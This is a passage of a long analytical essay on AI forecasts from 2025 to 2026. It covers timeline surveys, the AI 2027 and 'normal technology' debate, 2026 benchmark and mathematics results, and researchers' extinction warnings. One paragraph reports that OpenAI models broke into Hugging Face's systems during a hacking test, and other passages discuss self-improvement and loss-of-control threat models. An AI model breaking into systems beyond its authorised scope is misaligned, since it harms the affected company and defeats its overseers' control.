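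Leaders with similar forecasts also disagreed about oversight. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, when talk had turned to a race against China, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". This is the change O'Sullivan describes. Amodei, however, publicly opposed a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. Anthropic then supported a Californian law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. That December, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, arguing that American companies had to be free of cumbersome rules to win the race. The order supports O'Sullivan's point about urgency, but it was based on competition with China, not on anyone's claim to be humanity's guardian.

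O'Sullivan also warned that if the promises fail, the public will bear the cost of the data centres. Private companies have paid for most of them, so their shareholders would lose first. His warning became more plausible in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the industry's borrowing. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said the company wanted no such guarantee.

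### Social problems and technical solutions

The science journalist Adam Becker attacked the promise of abundance in *More Everything Forever*, published in April 2025. He argued that most of humanity's greatest problems have social causes and need social solutions, so more technology, energy or "intelligence" is unlikely to solve them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who once edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom, responded with a hostile review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He argued that Becker's distinction between social and technological solutions fails because technology includes the ways people organise themselves. He cited the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who defined technology as the active human interface with the material world.

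Defining "technology" broadly enough to include a tax system does not rescue the promise, because Becker can then say that the world needs that kind of technology more than it needs larger computers. Malaria is a better test of his view that the obstacles are social, and it supports him only in part. People still die of malaria although bed nets and drugs exist, which fits his view. But Amodei pointed out that the disease is hard to eradicate because patients need treatment each time they catch it, and that a vaccine people take once would make the campaign far simpler, so new technology can reduce a social problem without solving it.

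Becker ended by asking what people should hope for if not an immortal future in space, and replied "I don't know." Ćirković counted this as a sign of bankruptcy. Becker's answer is consistent with Carrico's view that no one group should choose humanity's destination, but it offers readers little alternative to Amodei's detailed list of cures.

### AGI in security policy

Lindsay, who teaches at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied what happens when these forecasts reach defence ministries. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Lindsay thought such proposals attracted people with something to sell. Defence contractors benefit if officials fear a Chinese victory, and established AI firms benefit from safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Security scholars use the term securitisation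 for the process by which officials come to treat an ordinary problem as a threat to survival. Lindsay also borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as talk meant to persuade, by people who do not care whether it is true.

An earlier forecast in security policy helped to feed an arms race even though it was false. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs showed by 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built its own large force.

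Lindsay's attack on the logic of AGI talk is less successful. He accused Henry Kissinger's last book of depending on contradictions, from which anyone can derive any conclusion (logicians call this the principle of explosion). Kissinger and his co-authors wrote that leaders might be unable to trust their best intelligence, and also that machines would kill with great precision. Both can be true, because a precise weapon can hit a target chosen from a forged report.

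Lindsay defined AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking, and put the chance of it arriving by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. He based this on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn", from which he also inferred that people would still have to supply the judgement and values in war. But a machine can meet Amodei's definition by doing the work of a Nobel Prize winner, whether or not it cares about the result, and the progress of 2026 made odds near zero much harder to defend. Lindsay's practical worries, such as a financial crisis after a crash in AI shares or generals who overrate automation, do not depend on those odds.

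### How a promise becomes a requirement

O'Sullivan argued that forecasts of superintelligence are self-fulfilling because they attract money and talent. In the 1990s, the Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how this can happen, in what they called the promise–requirement cycle. It begins when somebody points to a promising technical opportunity. If enough people accept the promise, funders give researchers money and time to pursue it. The promise then becomes a target, and researchers who miss it have failed. Each forecast also suggests roles for others, such as suppliers and rivals, who take them up because they expect everyone else to do the same.

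Moore's law was one of their examples. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, to about 64, and predicted ten more doublings, to 65,000, by 1975. He later slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. In 1987 American chip makers and the Defense Department set up a joint research body, Sematech, to catch up with Japan. From 1992 the industry wrote shared roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need from lenses, chemicals and testing equipment, up to fifteen years ahead. Each generation shrank the features on a chip to about 0.7 times their former length, which roughly halved the area of each transistor, so twice as many fitted in the same space. Later editions of the roadmap coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it, which showed suppliers and researchers where to work.

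The published dates changed what companies did. The 1994 roadmap scheduled chips with features of 0.18 micrometres for 2001, but firms that wanted to beat their rivals tried to improve on that date, and such chips reached the market in 1999. The pace also depended on increasing effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that the doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

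The roadmaps cannot fully explain Moore's law, which had already held for 27 years when the first one appeared. Planning also could not remove physical limits. In the mid-2000s processors stopped getting much faster with each generation because they ran too hot, and the industry published its last roadmap of this kind in 2016.

Other promises have gone through the whole cycle and failed. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and converse. The United States and Britain feared falling behind and felt obliged to start large programmes of their own. The project ended in 1992 with little commercial result.

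Meta promised superintelligence while competing for researchers and raising its capital spending. In June 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in a memo, obtained by Fortune (2025), that superintelligence was "coming into sight", and he put Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's recruiting drive began before the memo and included offers of hundreds of millions of dollars to some researchers, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's head of research had told his staff that the company was revising their pay in response. On the day Zuckerberg published his note, Meta told investors that it would spend $66 billion to $72 billion on capital projects that year, about $30 billion more than in 2024.

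Altman's post *Three Observations* (February 2025) claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence might cost ten times as much as the last. He also claimed that the value of each gain grows faster than exponentially. If successive gains multiply value by twelve, fifteen and twenty while cost rises tenfold each time, the return keeps improving and no budget is too large. Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He based his claim about cost on measurements but offered none for value. I. J. Good's megakeynes argument was similar, in that a large enough payoff justified any cost.

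Moore's law differed mainly in having a target that could be checked, because engineers could measure a transistor and everybody knew whether a generation had arrived on time. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes part of the AI field's habit of overpromising to the vagueness of its central terms, and the leaders' essays support his point. Amodei defined his target in some detail, but Altman and Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was near without saying how anyone would recognise it. A target that nobody can check still attracts money, but it gives investors and the public no clear moment at which to conclude that the promise has failed.

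### Can a baseless prediction make itself true?

Critics have called the prediction of superintelligence both baseless and self-fulfilling. O'Sullivan wrote of "imaginary future minds" and argued in the same essay that the future was narrowing to match the prediction. According to Ćirković, Becker similarly contradicted himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while wanting heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it.

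Regulating an impossible project makes sense if the attempt does harm. Governments ban the sale of fake cancer cures because buyers lose money and may give up real treatment. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can likewise object to the electricity, money and political influence that companies gain by pursuing it. Becker would contradict himself only if he also feared superintelligence itself. Ćirković made the same mistake about space travel. He thought it inconsistent to say that people will never settle other planets and that trying to will waste resources, but a project that cannot succeed can still waste resources.

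O'Sullivan's version is stronger because he thought the forecast could change the technology. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a false rumour that it is insolvent. A baseless prediction can therefore come true because people believe it, but only if people can bring about what it predicts.

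The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how the public will react can often publish a forecast that allows for the reaction and still proves accurate. There can be more than one such forecast. Suppose that spending $10 billion a year gives a 5 per cent chance of superintelligence within a decade, that spending $500 billion a year gives a 50 per cent chance, and that investors spend the larger sum only if they think the chance is above 20 per cent. A forecast of 5 per cent then keeps spending low and is accurate, while a forecast of 50 per cent raises spending and is also accurate. If superintelligence is impossible, the only accurate forecast is zero, however much investors spend.

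On Lindsay's estimate, no amount of money would produce a superintelligence, so he cannot also say that the prediction is making itself true. O'Sullivan can say this, but then he can no longer set aside the dangers Bostrom described as a distraction from real politics. If enough money could produce a superintelligence, those dangers are possible results of the spending O'Sullivan objects to, and they would be one of the best reasons for the democratic control he wants.

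Company leaders face a similar problem. If the higher forecast is accurate only because people believe it and spend accordingly, superintelligence is not inevitable, and people can refuse Altman's request to "go build." Amodei could reply that the lower forecast cannot come true, because an investor who holds back alone leaves the prize to others. A single company would lose out this way, as Meta's effect on OpenAI's payroll showed. Laws and treaties exist partly for such cases, since they can change what every company expects of its rivals at the same time.

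## Forecasts and evidence, 2025 and 2026

James O'Sullivan complains that forecasts always put human-level AI five to twenty years away, which anyone can check against the record. If he is right, the dates reflect forecasters' habits and nobody should plan around them. His complaint fails if the dates have moved closer, although the forecasts may still be wrong.

### Twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first careful count of AI predictions. Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. They took 95 dated predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of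 the 33 others. They called the expert figure "weak evidence" of a preference for that distance. They also tested and rejected the theory that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths so that it can rescue them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error, which they acknowledged when AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* pointed it out. They had read one column as separating experts from other people, but it recorded whether a forecast rested on authority, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared on both sides. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Among people working on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent among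 futurists and 27 per cent among other AI researchers. Another 23 per cent of those other researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead. "A couple of decades" therefore fairly describes the predictions of AGI enthusiasts but not those of the whole field.

If forecasters always put a date twenty years away, it moves a year later every year, and repeated surveys show whether that happened. In a series of surveys that began in 2016, researchers who publish at leading conferences estimate when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest round, except the one for 2019, which comes from *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey with a slightly looser definition ("every or almost every task").

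| Year of survey | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Until 2022 the forecast date hardly moved, so the wait shrank by about a year every year. Over the next two years the date moved seventeen years earlier. A critic can point out that the latest wait, eighteen years, falls inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala distrusted. But the wait has fallen from 45 years, which would not have happened if the date were constantly receding.

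The dates are less reliable than the direction in which they have moved. The 2024 survey's forecast for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years after its forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply, even though such machines could do every job. The gap was wider in 2023, when the dates were 2116 and 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. The organisers of the newest round suspect that it under-represents staff of the leading companies, who now publish less.

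More recent surveys disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 a standing panel of experts gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not arrive this century, the date with an even chance is about 2057. The panel used a strict definition, under which the system had to beat 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the tasks of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in October, 22 per cent of 103 researchers told the website Cybernews that AGI already existed. The Cybernews definition required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual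 tasks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AGI means, and narrower predictions make a better test.

### Two essays and their record

In April 2025 two groups published opposing accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month scenario of the intelligence explosion Good described. In it, coding agents (AI systems that program on their own) speed up AI research, which produces better agents. During 2027 a leading company goes from automating all its programming to superintelligence.

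Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, that its effects will take decades to spread, and that we should not picture it deciding its own future. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Their position is close to Dale Carrico's, though they argue from the history of inventions rather than from rhetoric, as he did. The AI 2027 team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicting that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of self-improvement that would make their opponents' calculations irrelevant.

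In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts like these with what happened. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and what they expected within six months mostly took six to eighteen. The table gives some of Todd's cases, with one from the expert panel and one from the AI 2027 team's own grading.

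| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers | Todd, August 2025: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd, August 2025: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task done with 80% success | Expert panel, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
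| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at a yearly rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, at a yearly rate | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing faults in real software | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

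Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in finding that sceptics did badly, but he also reports the forecasts he got wrong. Most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Good benchmark scores are weak evidence of when AGI will come. Epoch AI, a research group, compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups forecast AI progress in 2025 about equally well (*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think the tests measure the wrong thing.

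In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July. The scenario puts the leap to superintelligence roughly 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the leap would come after 32 to 51 months, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

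Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is harder to assess. They gave no end date for the period they described, and they thought it futile to picture what would come after it, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. That may be wise, but a forecast of change over decades is compatible with almost anything that happens in its second year.

### How fast AI spreads

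Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from getting people to use it. In earlier work they listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that were decades old, mainly because people distrust complicated models where mistakes are serious. They cite a sepsis-detection tool built by the software company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also object to relying on large user counts. Forty per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

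The AI 2027 team replied that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious. The team cited a study that found 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, which they could do without their hospitals buying anything or training anyone. The reply is strong on access but weaker on effects, since a doctor who once asked ChatGPT to check a treatment plan counts as a user.

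Figures from late 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on the wider economy. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Walmart's trial of buying through ChatGPT disappointed and that OpenAI's and Perplexity's web-browsing agents struggled to attract users. But companies pay $100 billion a year for AI, which suggests that they use it substantially. AI has spread quickly in a few trades, above all programming, and slowly in the rest.

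The AI 2027 team can accept all of that, because their argument needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Inside an AI company, few regulators or reluctant managers slow adoption. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI's benefits and dangers come mainly from its use in the world, so the speed of progress inside AI companies matters less. In autumn 2026, an unreleased model settled a famous mathematical problem. This is a counterexample, but a special one, because mathematicians can check a proof without a factory, patient or permit. Most things people want from AI still require someone to deploy it.

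In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens largely accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption but objects to their conclusion. She argues that the slowness comes from institutions, and that a gradual change can still be unlike any before it. Her logic is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor also use "normal" to say how governments should respond, and it matters a great deal to a minister whether there are five years to respond or fifty.

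### Speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero taught itself to play superhuman chess in hours because it could play against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because engineers could not let cars learn by crashing. Drug testing and economic policy have the same difficulty, since every experiment is on people.

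The AI 2027 team pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They attributed the delay in driverless cars to machines learning too little from each example, and thought engineers could improve this. They are probably right about learning, although teenagers have already spent sixteen years watching things move. But people also have to find out whether the driver is safe, and quicker learning does not shorten that test. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drive, so a driverless car would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than a human driver.

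The limit does not apply to AI research itself, where most experiments run on computers. Here Narayanan and Kapoor argued instead that researchers crowd around popular ideas and that automation would grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Their opponents agreed that there would be no such moment, but replied that gradual change can still be steep, as on Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point next to it.

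In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

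The forecasters changed their dates in response. Their previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had made the dates only slightly earlier. They now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. O'Sullivan's complaint does not fit this record, since the forecasters moved the date back in February and forward in November as figures came in. They also did not call the outcome inevitable. Their dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they called for one.

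Faster work at one company does not amount to an intelligence explosion. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in the sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that programs that rewrite their own code do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The same caution applies to METR's estimate. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink too quickly from one generation of AI to the next, and a single estimate cannot show whether they will shrink that quickly. The estimate is also consistent with the gradual growth that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, which would give Anthropic only a lead over its rivals. Further estimates in 2027 should help to distinguish gradual growth from an explosion.

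### Does "superintelligence" mean anything?

Carrico had refused to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its advocates could say what "intelligent" meant. Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful version of the objection, writing that intelligence has no single scale and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They saw no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

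The AI 2027 team replied with a joke paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, although cases like a long thin snake or a hot-air balloon make "larger" hard to define. One thing can exceed another in every respect that matters even if no single scale ranks them. The usual definition of superintelligence relies on that kind of comparison, so it is meaningful.

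The argument about people who have AI to help them is weaker. oliviahelens notes that if people always get credit for the tools they use, no improvement in the tools can count as machines overtaking them. After the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he held for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. She writes that by about 2013 the person added nothing.

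Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits performance and that people are already close to the limit. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster who says 70 averages 0.21, and someone who says 60 averages 0.22. Even a far more intelligent forecaster could therefore improve on the second score by only 0.01.

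But the 70 per cent depends on what the forecaster knows. If a better-informed forecaster can divide those events into two equal groups, one with a 95 per cent chance and the other with 45, the average score falls to about 0.15. Nobody knows how much such information remains to be found. The AI 2027 team note that the best known methods have improved several times since the 1980s, which is a reason to doubt that people are already exactly at the limit. They also concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since there may be little room left for improvement.

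### What machines did in 2026

METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, mostly in software, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model that fails half the time on tasks of that length still needs someone to check its work, which helps explain why companies with good tools do not always profit from them.

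ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles meant to test reasoning rather than stored knowledge. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1 per cent. About eight months later, in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same version, and 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference between Astra's two scores shows that results depend on the set-up around a model.

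The greatest surprise came in mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve something like a Millennium problem in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium problems. In 2025 a quarter of an expert panel put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw such progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

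On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* answered an open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The proof's example is a vortex that spirals inward and speeds up as it shrinks. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and spent another 17 translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

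The Clay Institute accepts either a proof that smooth flow always continues or a proof that it can fail. For the second, its rules allow a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof used one. That proof satisfies the wording of the problem but leaves out the case many mathematicians cared about most, in which a fluid breaks down without an outside force. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a proof of that case too, according to *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

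A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed in October that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof does not correspond to the written one, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). People have checked the result less thoroughly than the later one on the Riemann hypothesis, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. The Navier–Stokes prize is some way off, because the rules require journal publication and then two years of scrutiny. In the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), its officers welcomed the growing understanding of Navier–Stokes and saw value in taking time to judge. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

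In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859, to explain why it is hard to predict when AI will arrive. They wrote that people can predict "grind", meaning progress that comes from more money and labour, but not insight, and that nobody could say when someone would have the insight to prove the hypothesis. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with an unreleased version of Claude. Port recounts in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Alpöge supplied the first strategy and Claude later found several decisive steps. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof.

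These results weaken Armstrong and Sotala's distinction, because on Navier–Stokes a great deal of computing did work that had seemed to need human insight. Mathematics suits this method unusually well. A computer can reject a false proof with very little effort, so thousands of agents can make wrong attempts without much loss, whereas each wrong guess about a new drug takes a trial to rule out.

The proofs also did not resolve the complaint about who decides. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between the AI companies and their field. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been among those closing in on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its answer, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the result as "not without controversy". James Maynard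 of Oxford, who signed the statement, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166 pages. OpenAI then set up an advisory group of mathematicians, but its role excluded advice on how fast the company should go. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147 pages private while five physicists decided what to do with them. Carrico wanted experts to explain technical change to the people it affects, but in this case the experts were themselves waiting for an explanation.

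### Intelligence, lifespan and plenty

Almost all of this evidence bears on superintelligence, only one of Carrico's three goals. Machines now do some mathematics that the best mathematicians had failed to do for decades, so it is no longer reasonable to say that such systems only recombine what people already know, or that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is about zero. Kurzweil's date of 2029 now falls between the AI 2027 team's forecast and the dates in the surveys. Doubts about breadth remain more credible, because superintelligence would have to excel in nearly every field, including those where computers can't check the answers. Just over half of the researchers Cybernews surveyed thought that even AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

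The progress of 2026 is much weaker evidence about superlongevity. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest documented life. AI may well help researchers find treatments for ageing, but doctors would have to wait fifty years to prove directly that a drug lets 60-year-olds live to 110. They could save time by using an earlier sign of slower ageing, such as a blood test, but they would first have to show that the sign predicts how long people live. Dario Amodei's own list of limits on what intelligence can do begins with this kind of delay.

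The best evidence so far on superabundance is a set of forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect American growth. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, that they expected moderate progress in AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry's specialists expected growth above 4 per cent. Forecasters have badly underestimated AI's abilities, so they may be underestimating its economic effects too, although they have been right about those so far. Growth of 4 per cent a year would double output in about eighteen years. American output per person has more than quadrupled since 1950, but Americans still argue about who should pay for pensions and hospitals.

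## Extinction warnings and the charge of salesmanship, autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI published its answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. In seven posts on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Many critics replied that talk of extinction is a way of selling AI. Events over the next three months make it possible to test that charge.

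### Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton and Wang

Coxon expected to be accused of salesmanship. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives tone down in public what they fear in private. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* covers his account of why they carry on. He thought many staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but believed that someone less careful would get there first if they stopped. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that people inside a company should not take on everyone's behalf.

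The Anthropic researcher had some hope that American laboratories would agree to slow down, because of an incident that summer. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he was leaving the industry altogether.

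Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten was for a century. Spread evenly over those periods, Ord's figure is about 0.1 per cent a year and Hubinger's is at least 1 per cent.

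On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Within a week Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had urged slower development. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) concluded that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts.

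In late November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, added his own warning. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, days after Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Common Dreams, he warned that people might lose control of machines a thousand times smarter than themselves, and asked the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that any government should make it do so.

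### How "Super Intelligence" became the government's word

Between those two warnings, the US government adopted the word. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. He also asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 replied, and 65 per cent preferred "super", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. On 29 September, a few hours after a White House lunch with technology executives about the risks of AI, he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

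The full text of Trump's order appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, though not in laws, and need not change old documents. For now the new term covers exactly what the law already calls artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The credit-scoring programs Jaron Lanier complained about in 2000 would probably meet it. The order gave the president's science adviser sixty days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

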